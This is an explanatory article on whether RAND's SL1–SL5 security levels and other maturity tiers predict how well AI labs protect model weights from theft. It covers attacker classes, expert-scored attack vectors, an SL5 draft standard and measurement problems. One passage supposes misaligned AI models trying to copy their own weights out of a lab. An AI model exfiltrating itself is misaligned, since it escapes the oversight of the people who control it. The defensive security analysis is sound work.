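# Do security maturity tiers predict protection of frontier AI model weights?

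## Model weights, attackers and the kinds of security tier

A security tier is a step on an ordered scale. Governments, auditors and companies use such scales to rate how well an organisation guards its systems or data. The best-known scale in artificial intelligence is the five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, drew up for companies building frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The levels concern the theft of a model's weights. Whether a company with a higher level is less likely to lose its weights depends on what kind of scale the level comes from and who is trying to steal them.

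### What a thief gets

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large arithmetic formula, and its weights are the numbers in that formula. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on an enormous body of text, measure how far its output is from what it should be, and adjust each number slightly. The finished weights contain the results of that work. RAND quotes reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. The weights take up terabytes of storage, which can fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

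Building an equal model from scratch requires data, chips and training methods, but someone who copies the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that this computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four to every three words). The architecture specifies how the weights are used in the model's calculations. An engineer can memorize it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. This is partly why RAND concentrated on the weights, which are large enough that copying them should be noticeable on a network and which most staff never need to read in full.

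An owner whose model weights are stolen loses control of the model as well as the trade secret. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy. Models whose developers publish the weights on purpose give some idea of what a thief could do. CBS News headlined a 2026 article about them *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

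A company cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, and every further copy works as well as the original. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. This matters when judging a security claim, because a single successful theft is enough to lose the weights, even if the lab repelled every earlier attempt.

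Rivals can get some of the same value more slowly through distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six Chinese firms of doing this across millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting nearer to the weights. But distillation produces only an imitation of the model, and the developer can try to block the accounts involved. The advisory is better evidence of how much rivals want these models than of how well anyone guards the weights.

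### Who might try

Opportunistic attackers do not much care whom they attack. They use tools that anyone can download, look for systems missing a known security fix, and try passwords that others have already stolen or guessed.

Criminal groups choose their targets more carefully. They invest in each one, write phishing messages good enough to fool a particular employee, and presumably give up when an attack would cost more than it is likely to earn. RAND puts industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist organisations in the same category.

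Insiders are employees or contractors who already have legitimate access. Some act out of grievance or greed. Others act because someone bribes or threatens them, or because they work for an outside organisation that got them hired. Since insiders can act for themselves or for another attacker, they are hard to rank on a scale from weak to strong. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many things, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

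State intelligence services can prepare for years, stockpile zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) and combine hacking with bribery, wiretaps or a physical break-in. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. But even a rich state gives its full effort to only a few targets, and RAND treats a state's routine operations and its top-priority ones as separate classes of attack.

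These descriptions are better read as levels of skill and effort than as a list of organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate points out in its *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) that a group capable of advanced methods may use them on one target and basic methods on the next. Headcount is also a poor guide to what a group can do. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did it as part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, so it was not a crime. The break-in suggests that a few skilled people with a good AI model can now do what once took a larger team. If so, attackers can reach a higher level while a defender's tier stays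 the same.

### Four kinds of tier

Process tiers rate how settled and repeatable an organisation's security practices are. The Cybersecurity Framework from NIST (2024), the US standards institute, has four tiers: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. At Tier 1, an organisation handles risk case by case. At Tier 3, management has formally approved the practices, written them into policy and applied them across the organisation. NIST describes the tiers as a measure of rigour in governing and managing risk, and does not specify which security controls an organisation should use.

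The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, Version 2.1* (2022), known as C2M2, is more detailed. A company earns a level from MIL0 to MIL3 separately in each of ten domains, such as access control or incident response. Higher levels require more complete security activities. At MIL1 a company needs some inventory of its important equipment, and at MIL3 the inventory must cover everything and stay current. Higher levels also require the company to establish these activities more firmly, through documented procedures and a budget at MIL2, then assigned responsibility, trained staff and tracking of results at MIL3. The department acknowledges that talented people can get high-quality results with ad hoc practices, but objects that those results depend on who is doing the work.

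For control-list tiers, the assessor counts security measures, or controls. One example is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which is mostly a list of requirements despite its name. The U.S. Department of Defense uses it to check that its contractors protect the government information they hold. Infosec Institute's *CMMC levels explained* lists 15 requirements at Level 1, 110 at Level 2, and those 110 plus 24 more at Level 3. Checks also get stricter at higher levels. Level 1 contractors assess themselves every year, while some Level 2 contractors need an outside assessor every three years.

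Australia's Essential Eight is also a control list, covering eight areas:

- patching applications
- patching operating systems
- multi-factor login
- administrator accounts
- control over which programs may run
- Microsoft Office macros
- browser and application settings
- backups

Some requirements are very concrete even at Maturity Level One, where an organisation must fix critical flaws in its online services within 48 hours of a patch coming out. But the agency chose the measures for each level with a particular standard of attacker in mind, so the scheme is partly defined by attackers. The agency also warns that Maturity Level Three, the highest, will not stop attackers who are willing and able to spend enough time, money and effort on a target.

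Product-assurance tiers rate how deeply an evaluator examined a piece of hardware or software. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, uses a scale from EAL1, where the evaluator tests that the product's functions work, to EAL7, where the developer must supply a formal mathematical description of the design. A higher rating gives better grounds for believing the claims made about the product, but those claims may still be modest, and the rating does not cover the company that installs it.

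Attacker-defined tiers specify which attackers a system should stop. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, has levels from SL 0 to SL 4. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* lists them by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation, starting with casual or accidental violations at SL 1. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, which is vendor documentation, associates SL 2 with cybercriminals and lone hackers, SL 3 with hacktivists and terrorists, and SL 4 with nation states. The standards also include a maturity model, which ISASecure's guide lists under a separate heading.

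RAND's levels are of this kind. Each one answers to a class of attacking operation, which RAND worked out with the experts it consulted.

| Level | Operations the system should stop | RAND's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
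| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hacker groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state puts first |

RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The abbreviation "SL" is also used on an industrial security scale, which can cause confusion. RAND places organised crime at SL3, while Schneider Electric reads the industrial scale as placing it at SL 2, so a factory and an AI lab that both claim "SL3" are claiming different things.

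Real schemes borrow from one another. RAND gives each of its levels a list of controls, called a benchmark, and the SL3 benchmark includes future compliance with CMMC Level 3. The four kinds of tier differ in what a person claims by quoting the number: that an organization works in an orderly way, that it has certain measures in place, that someone examined a product closely, or that a particular attacker will probably fail.

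A single company can do well on some of these and badly on others. Imagine a lab with 300 staff. Its security policies are written, approved and used company-wide, so an assessor puts it at Tier 3 on NIST's scale. It patches on time, requires strong logins and keeps tested backups, and it reaches Maturity Level Two on the Essential Eight. It stores its encryption keys in a device with a respectable Common Criteria rating. But it also lets 150 researchers read the full weights from their usual working environment, because that makes experiments quicker, and nothing limits how much data leaves the network. One researcher with a grudge could copy the weights without breaking into anything. RAND's benchmark for SL3 requires authorised users to access the weights only through software that makes copying harder, so this lab is at SL2 at best.

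A lab with a low maturity rating can also protect its weights well. Two experienced engineers might keep a model on an isolated machine behind one narrow interface without ever writing down a procedure. An assessor using C2M2 could not rate them above MIL1. Yet, at least until one of them left, they might stop a thief who would quickly steal the larger lab's weights.

### Why anyone wants a single level

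RAND notes that general frameworks have recently moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. That suits a company that bears its own losses, but it works less well when a theft would hurt people outside the company, because organisations can reach very different ideas of what "secure" means and outsiders have no way to compare them. A common scale hides a lot behind a single number, but it gives regulators and security teams the same vocabulary. It also helps outsiders. For example, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed reports from December 2026 that the two companies stood at or just below RAND's level 3. From that level, a reader with no access to either company could tell which attackers were supposed to be the problem. RAND also warns that a fixed list can draw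 attention away from what a particular organisation needs.

Several AI developers have published policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. They need a way to state how much security is enough, and a security level can also serve that purpose. Buyers use levels similarly. For example, the Defense Department can write a CMMC level into a contract without inspecting every supplier itself.

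The U.S. Department of Energy (2021) reported that American energy companies had used C2M2 for nearly a decade to evaluate their capabilities and optimise their security investments. A target level gives a security chief a specific goal to ask the board to fund. But the department also advises companies to weigh the cost of a level against its benefits, and says the highest level in every domain may not be worth having. Reaching higher levels is expensive for an AI lab. RAND warns that expense and effort rise significantly from level to level, and it judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

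The benefit of a higher tier is much harder to estimate. It requires comparing how likely organisations one tier apart are to lose what they guard, and to which attackers. The type of attacker matters, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in a given year opportunists have a 10 per cent chance of getting a lab's weights and a hostile state has a 30 per cent chance, independently of each other. The lab's chance of losing the weights to at least one of them is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37 per cent. Now suppose the lab moves up a tier, which cuts the opportunists' chance to 2 per cent and leaves the state's unchanged. The overall chance becomes 1 − (0.98 × 0.7), or about 31 per cent. A study that counted only opportunistic break-ins would report a fivefold improvement, even though the lab's overall risk had fallen only from 37 to 31 per cent.

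## Establishing what a claimed level asserts

An AI company that says it has reached SL3 could mean that criminal groups and insiders would probably fail to steal its weights, which is how RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines the level. The company could instead mean that it has put in place the measures on RAND's benchmark list for SL3. An auditor can check whether those measures are in place, but not whether a future theft attempt would fail.

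RAND calls each security level's benchmark an estimate of the minimum a system needs to meet that level's goal. A company that lacks many of the measures in the SL3 benchmark is therefore probably below SL3, but a company that has all of them might still be below it.

### What each level promises

RAND sorted attacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which correspond to security levels SL1 to SL5. The categories depend on how many people take part, how long they work, how much they spend and what they start with.

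| Level | Wording of the promise | Largest operation it covers, roughly | What the attackers start with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | "can likely thwart" OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days, $1,000 | Nothing |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most" OC2 efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| SL3 | "can likely thwart" OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access to sensitive systems |
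| SL4 | "can likely thwart most" standard OC4 operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND doesn't put a number on "likely" or "most", so "likely" could mean 60 per cent or 95 per cent. An SL3 system would fail to stop four in ten criminal groups on the first reading and one in twenty on the second. A lab could also meet SL4 in good faith and still lose its weights to an ordinary state operation. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, since a company could satisfy it with a plausible argument.

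The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, so many real operations will fall between two of them. For example, a team of thirty with $3 million is stronger than OC3 and weaker than OC4, so an SL3 claim does not cover it.

OC3 is an odd mixture of ten-person hacking teams and insiders, such as a senior researcher who has little money and no hacking skill but can already reach the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, but it acknowledges that the measures overlap only in part. The SL3 benchmark therefore combines the measures against both, and a lab may have implemented only those aimed at outside hackers. Anyone judging an SL3 claim should ask about the two sets of measures separately.

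The meaning of a claimed security level also depends on which systems it covers. RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service that customers query, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. A lab might guard its training cluster very well but install the same weights at a customer's site, which the claim may not cover.

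A level's name can also cause confusion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scheme to the techniques and know-how behind a model, adding five insight levels (ISL1 to ISL5) and renaming the original levels WSL1 to WSL5. It gives the example of a lab that pursues WSL4 for its weights and keeps ISL2 for its insights.

### How RAND derived the levels

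RAND's main evidence comes from interviews with 32 experts (its concluding chapter says 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had done so previously. Six came from government national security, six from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. Two seems few, given that defending against insiders determines whether a lab gets past SL2.

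From these interviews and published sources, RAND compiled its 38 attack vectors. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

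RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. The vast majority of the listed vectors have been used in practice, so the list has a fairly solid empirical base.

RAND then asked experts how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. They gave scores from 1 to 5, commented on draft results, and debated them in workshops. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance of success, from up to 20 per cent for a 1 to more than 80 per cent for a 5. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND overruled experts only where known cases contradicted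 them.

The scores determined each security measure's level, which is the lowest one whose attackers score above 1 on the vector the measure defends against. The table below applies this rule to five of the vectors, using RAND's scores.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Measures start at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
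| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Placing a candidate in a job at the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Across the whole list, 10 of the 38 vectors score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The biggest jump comes at SL3, where bribery, extortion, wiretaps and several kinds of physical intrusion all come into range. (RAND's text counts eight vectors that only states can use, but its table shows nine.)

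The rule is sensible for drawing up a list, but it can leave risks uncovered. A score of 1 can mean a chance of nearly one in five, and the rule alone does not require a measure against a vector with that score. For example, it does not require SL3 to stop attackers from placing an agent in a job, even though a well-funded industrial spy might occasionally manage it.

A larger gap arises because RAND told the experts to imagine an average tech company with only the security that is available everywhere, equivalent to the SL1 benchmark. For vectors that consist of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the defence was present. So the score of 4 for bribery at OC3 means that bribery would probably work at an ordinary company, but it isn't an estimate of how often bribery would work at a company with SL3's insider-threat programme and its rules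 requiring several people to approve sensitive actions.

In deriving its benchmarks, RAND did not test SL3 or SL4 against the attackers each is supposed to stop, so the claim that each benchmark would stop its attackers is expert judgement. A test would have required a second set of scores, with OC3 attacking the SL3 benchmark and OC4 attacking the SL4 benchmark. RAND settled the contents of each benchmark through repeated rounds of expert comment, in which it also considered how measures interact and how many layers of defence a system needs. It says this was not a strict formulaic process.

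A reader also cannot convert the scores into a probability of theft, because an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain.

RAND had a good reason to rely on experts. Many of the national security specialists it interviewed said the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about. A tally of publicly known breaches would therefore make advanced attacks look rarer and harder than they are. But secrecy also makes the experts' judgements hard to correct, because a security chief who has never noticed a state intruder may have either good defences or poor monitoring.

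The scores can also go out of date. RAND flagged seven attack vectors that it thought could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific ones. It did not flag the discovery of zero-days, but the 2026 break-in at OpenAI by a small team using Claude suggests that it should have. A lab that met the SL2 definition in 2024 may therefore not meet it now.

### Where the experts agreed

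The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, with some wanting it slightly stricter or looser and some wanting to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. RAND reports that some experts thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

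These two views can't both be close to the truth. If the first is right, most of the spending on SL4 and SL5 is wasted, whereas if the second is right, SL5 protects a lab against lesser attackers but very little against the attacker it is named for. RAND's benchmarks fall between the two views, which makes them a reasonable compromise but doesn't show that they are correct.

The experts also disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They had a heated debate about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold weights. Some considered this an extremely useful defence that need not disrupt normal work, and others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

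They found it easier to agree on which measures belong on a list than on which ones matter most. So when a lab meets 90 per cent of a benchmark, it's unclear whether the missing tenth is trivial or decisive. They agreed overwhelmingly that everything else depends on modern, well-run basic infrastructure, and that confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a chip is processing it, would be a major improvement once it was ready for production.

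RAND writes that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that they should inform a security team's decisions without overriding them. It also expected to have to correct the benchmarks. A company that advertises "SL3 compliance" is therefore using them in a way RAND advised against.

RAND justifies publishing levels anyway partly by the need for a common scale. Another reason is that in 2024 the AI companies' own safety policies did not yet set out concrete plans for security measures. A rough list debated by a wide range of experts gave the companies a starting point, and it can show when a company consistently falls short of what experts expect. The way RAND derived the benchmarks supports using them to spot weak security, but not to certify strong security.

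### Tiers inside the levels

Besides CMMC Level 3, RAND includes other outside requirements in its benchmarks at every level, often from schemes that have their own tiers.

| Level | What the benchmark imports |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | "Traditional" stage of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model |
| SL2 | "Initial" stage of the same model; NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | "Advanced" stage; NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent; CMMC Level 3 in future |
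| SL4 | "Optimal" stage; FedRAMP High; SLSA Level 3 for all software used |
| SL5 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI material |

CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Zero trust is a way of designing networks so that no person or device gets access just by being inside, and CISA's model rates how far an organisation has moved towards it. NIST SP 800-171 sets out how contractors should protect sensitive but unclassified government information. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and High is its strictest baseline. SLSA rates how well a software supplier can show that nobody tampered with a program while it was being built. SCI, or Sensitive Compartmented Information, is intelligence material that the US government restricts more tightly than other secrets.

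So a level that RAND defines by attackers depends partly on maturity tiers and control lists. This helps in judging the levels, because RAND's benchmarks are too new to have a track record, while some of the schemes it borrows have been in use for years. If companies with a good CMMC assessment are no harder to break into than others, that weakens the case for SL3. Thefts from FedRAMP High services or classified systems bear on SL4 and SL5 in the same way, and RAND names US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

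How much of a benchmark this evidence covers depends on whether one counts entries or requirements. Only three of the roughly 40 new entries in RAND's summary of SL3 are imported from other frameworks, but one of them, CMMC Level 3, contains 134 requirements, probably more than the rest of the list combined.

There is least evidence for the measures that matter most for protecting weights. CMMC and FedRAMP exist to protect documents, databases and government services. Their assessments do not test whether a narrow software interface stops researchers from copying a model, or whether a hardware limit on outgoing data would work. The experts RAND consulted acknowledged significant uncertainty about many AI-specific defences, and RAND left out two techniques, model pruning and network distillation, because it lacked evidence that they help.

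### Weak routes and repeated attempts

Even if every measure works about as well as the experts hoped, a lab's overall protection can be much worse than its protection against any one attack. RAND points out that different kinds of attack can often serve as independent paths to the weights, and that spending more on defending against one does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a strong defence against hacking is little use if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly guarded server.

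Suppose, for illustration, that there are nine independent routes to the weights, one for each of RAND's categories, and that the lab blocks each with probability 0.95. The chance that the lab blocks all nine is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, so an attacker who tries every route gets through more than a third of the time.

Now suppose a second lab blocks each of eight routes with probability 0.99 and the ninth, say bribery, with probability 0.70. It blocks all nine with probability 0.99⁸ × 0.70, or about 0.65. That is nearly the same as the first lab's total, although the second lab would look excellent in eight of the nine parts of an assessment. Perfecting its defences on those eight routes would raise its total only to 0.70, while raising the bribery defence to 0.95 would bring the total to about 0.88.

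An average score across categories is therefore a poor guide to a lab's level. RAND's benchmarks don't rely on averages, since each requires all the controls of the levels below it and covers many kinds of attack. A press release or summary rating may use an average.

The benchmarks also address the problem by requiring two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the second lab adds another layer against bribery that also works 70 per cent of the time, an attacker has to beat both, so the chance of stopping them rises from 0.70 to 0.91 and the total rises to about 0.84. But this calculation holds only if the layers are independent. If the same administrator can switch off both, bribing that person defeats both, and the second layer adds almost nothing.

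A separate problem is that RAND's scores are for a single operation. RAND notes that the combined chance of success is higher when many operations are likely. Suppose a lab stops nine operations out of ten, which seems a fair reading of "can likely thwart". Against 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, the lab would have to limit each attempt's chance of success to about one in 190.

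A valuable target could plausibly face twenty serious attempts over several years. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though they spread these over many targets.

Real attempts are not fully independent, which can change the answer a lot. Suppose one lab in ten has a hole that every attacker finds, and the other nine have none. A single operation against a lab picked at random succeeds with probability 0.10, as before. The chance that at least one of 20 operations against the same lab succeeds is also 0.10, because the later attempts only repeat the result of the first. Defenders may also learn from failed attacks, which lowers the risk, but attackers learn from them too. For a lab with a one-in-ten risk per attempt, the true figure could lie anywhere between 0.10 and the figure for independent attempts, or outside that range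 if attackers learn faster.

A statement that a lab is at SL3 does not specify how many attempts to expect or what period the statement covers. Someone relying on it would want both, because a one-in-ten chance of losing the weights to a single operation is a different risk from a one-in-ten chance over the life of the model.

### A standard for SL5

RAND described SL5 in outline and left out solutions that would need novel research or might not be feasible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the start of a detailed version. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data centre companies. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*,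 the group predicts that on the present course AI systems will be automating AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. It contains 43 controls, counting each enhancement separately, in ten families from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The largest families are system and communications protection, with 11 controls, and supply chain, with nine. For each control, the draft reprints NIST's text and adds the further requirements for SL5.

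The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the models and the few systems that must read the weights directly. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only approved, cryptographically signed code. Researchers cannot program interactively inside it. Experiments that don't need the weights run elsewhere on the closed network.

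Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues treat this limit as the hard cap that still holds if other defences fail or nobody notices the theft. They have not yet set a figure. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 116 days, which might not be slow enough because an OC5 operation can last for years. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take a little over three years. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that the enclave legitimately needs to send, and it may rule out training one model across several sites. RAND's experts were divided on this kind of rate limit, so the SL5 design relies heavily on a measure that some of them thought ineffective.

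The buildings follow an adapted subset of the US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals and controlled double-door entrances, and they allow no wireless devices. Staff fall into five sensitivity levels, with deeper background checks at each higher level. Only people at the top level may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The AI chips must keep the weights inaccessible to their host computer and reject unsigned code.

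This first version concentrates on the measures that take longest to put in place. Shielding is hard to add to a finished data centre, and chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they manufacture it. If labs wait until a model clearly needs SL5, they will be years late. The draft is therefore incomplete. Most controls from existing high-security baselines have yet to be added, so a lab could meet all 43 controls in the draft without meeting SL5.

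The standard is also broader than RAND's definition, which covers only theft or imitation of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research, software, and the data going into and out of the models, and to guard against sabotage. Their insider threats include misaligned AI models that might try to copy themselves out, though the draft has no measures specific to such models yet. Two companies could therefore both claim SL5 and mean different things.

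The draft carries some authority because security leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations contributed to it. But it is not a fully independent check on RAND, since at least three people are acknowledged in both the draft and RAND's report.

Some of the hardest parts of SL5 may require government involvement. A private company cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be enough for SL5. They mention classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, and new legal powers as alternatives. Government cooperation could also give labs access to stronger encryption equipment and trusted chip suppliers. The company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a facility meets the rules, and the draft lists as an open question how much assurance this gives compared with government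 accreditation.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's original report, argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a determined top-tier state. Nevo proposes government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, and wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials. Apart from a real attack, this would probably be the closest possible test of the SL4 and SL5 benchmarks against the attackers they are meant to stop.

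## Deciding what would count as prediction

RAND did not test its benchmarks against the attackers they are meant to stop, so a reader needs some other reason to think that a higher level means fewer thefts. The benchmarks lack evidence of predictive validity, the degree to which a rating given now forecasts a later result. Universities test the predictive validity of entrance exams by checking whether applicants with higher scores later get better grades. To test security tiers the same way, someone would rate a group of organisations, wait a few years, and record which of them suffered a successful intrusion.

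Cybersecurity has little evidence of this kind. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argues that policymakers can't describe empirically how secure the digital world is, or compare policies by how much harm they prevent.

### Ranking, calibration and transfer

Under a ranking test, tiers predict protection if organisations at higher tiers suffer fewer successful intrusions than similar organisations at lower tiers. This is enough for a buyer choosing between two suppliers, who needs to know which is safer but not by how much.

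Calibration is more demanding, because the stated chance of stopping an attack has to match the actual rate. RAND says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 operations. If "likely" means 80 per cent, about one in five OC3 operations against SL3 systems should succeed. A scale can rank well and still be badly calibrated. If SL2 systems stopped 30 per cent of OC3 operations and SL3 systems stopped 45 per cent, the levels would be in the right order, but most OC3 operations against SL3 systems would still succeed. A calibration test also needs a count of failed operations, which breach records generally lack.

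The transfer test is whether a result for one kind of attacker holds for another. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of research on which security measures work, cites a small example from a study of Google accounts. Multi-factor login tied to a device stopped 94 per cent of phishing-based attacks but only 76 per cent of targeted ones. It therefore failed four times as often when the attacker wanted a particular account (24 per cent instead of 6). State operations probably differ from mass phishing even more than these targeted attacks did.

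Most studies count ordinary intrusions, such as ransomware or stolen customer records, so applying them to AI labs also means generalizing from those losses to the theft of model weights. A tier might predict both equally well, but that would need evidence.

### Intrusions that nobody counts

Organisations with better monitoring find more of their own breaches, which can make good security look bad. The figures below are invented.

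| | Lower tier | Higher tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisations with an intrusion in a year | 20% | 10% |
| Share of intrusions they detect | 30% | 80% |
| Organisations reporting an intrusion | 6% | 8% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. The higher tier has half as many intrusions but reports a third more, because it is 2.7 times as good at detecting them. A higher tier will report more intrusions whenever its advantage in detection is larger than its advantage in prevention. Higher tiers usually require better monitoring, so this bias is partly built into the scales.

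An analyst who knew what share of intrusions was detected could correct the reported rate by dividing it by that share. But nobody can observe the share, because it depends on how many intrusions the defenders missed. A red team, meaning testers who attack an organisation with its permission, can estimate it by recording how often the defenders notice its attacks. The estimate would probably be too high for state intruders, who have more time and better tools for hiding.

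A government survey of Israeli companies illustrates the difficulty. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed answers from 993 firms, 46 per cent of which said they had needed to "handle" a cyber attack in the past 12 months. The question covered failed attempts as well as successful breaches, so a firm could truthfully answer yes even if its security staff had repelled every attack. A firm with no monitoring could lose all its files and still honestly answer no, because it had not noticed the theft.

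Thefts can also stay secret after someone discovers them. OpenAI's models were behind a hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*). The hack was not a theft of weights, and ten days is short, but the case shows that the victim of an intrusion may not be the one who knows about it. A lab whose weights are copied still has the originals and might never hear about the copy.

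Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, propose a way around part of this secrecy. Organisations have considered data on their security, incidents and losses too sensitive to share, but cryptographic methods can now compute totals for a group of peers without revealing any member's data. This would help account for thefts that labs know about but keep quiet, though not for thefts they have missed.

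### Organisations that differ in more than their tier

Even with perfect detection, comparing rated organisations can mislead, because nobody assigns tiers at random. The UK government requires firms to implement Cyber Essentials, a basic security scheme, before they can win certain contracts, so firms with the certificate include many that wanted government work. The certificate will look more effective than it is if such firms are better run than average, and less effective if government work attracts spies.

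*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a result that this kind of selection probably produced by itself. Among ransomware victims, 69 per cent of organisations with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without it. Multi-factor login does not restore encrypted files, so the likelier explanation is that organisations that adopt it are also better at other things, such as recovering from an attack.

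Researchers can also introduce selection through their choice of sample. Von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg studied 493 firms that had all paid direct costs from a cyber incident. That sample is reasonable for studying what makes incidents expensive, but it cannot show whether good security prevents them, because every firm had an incident.

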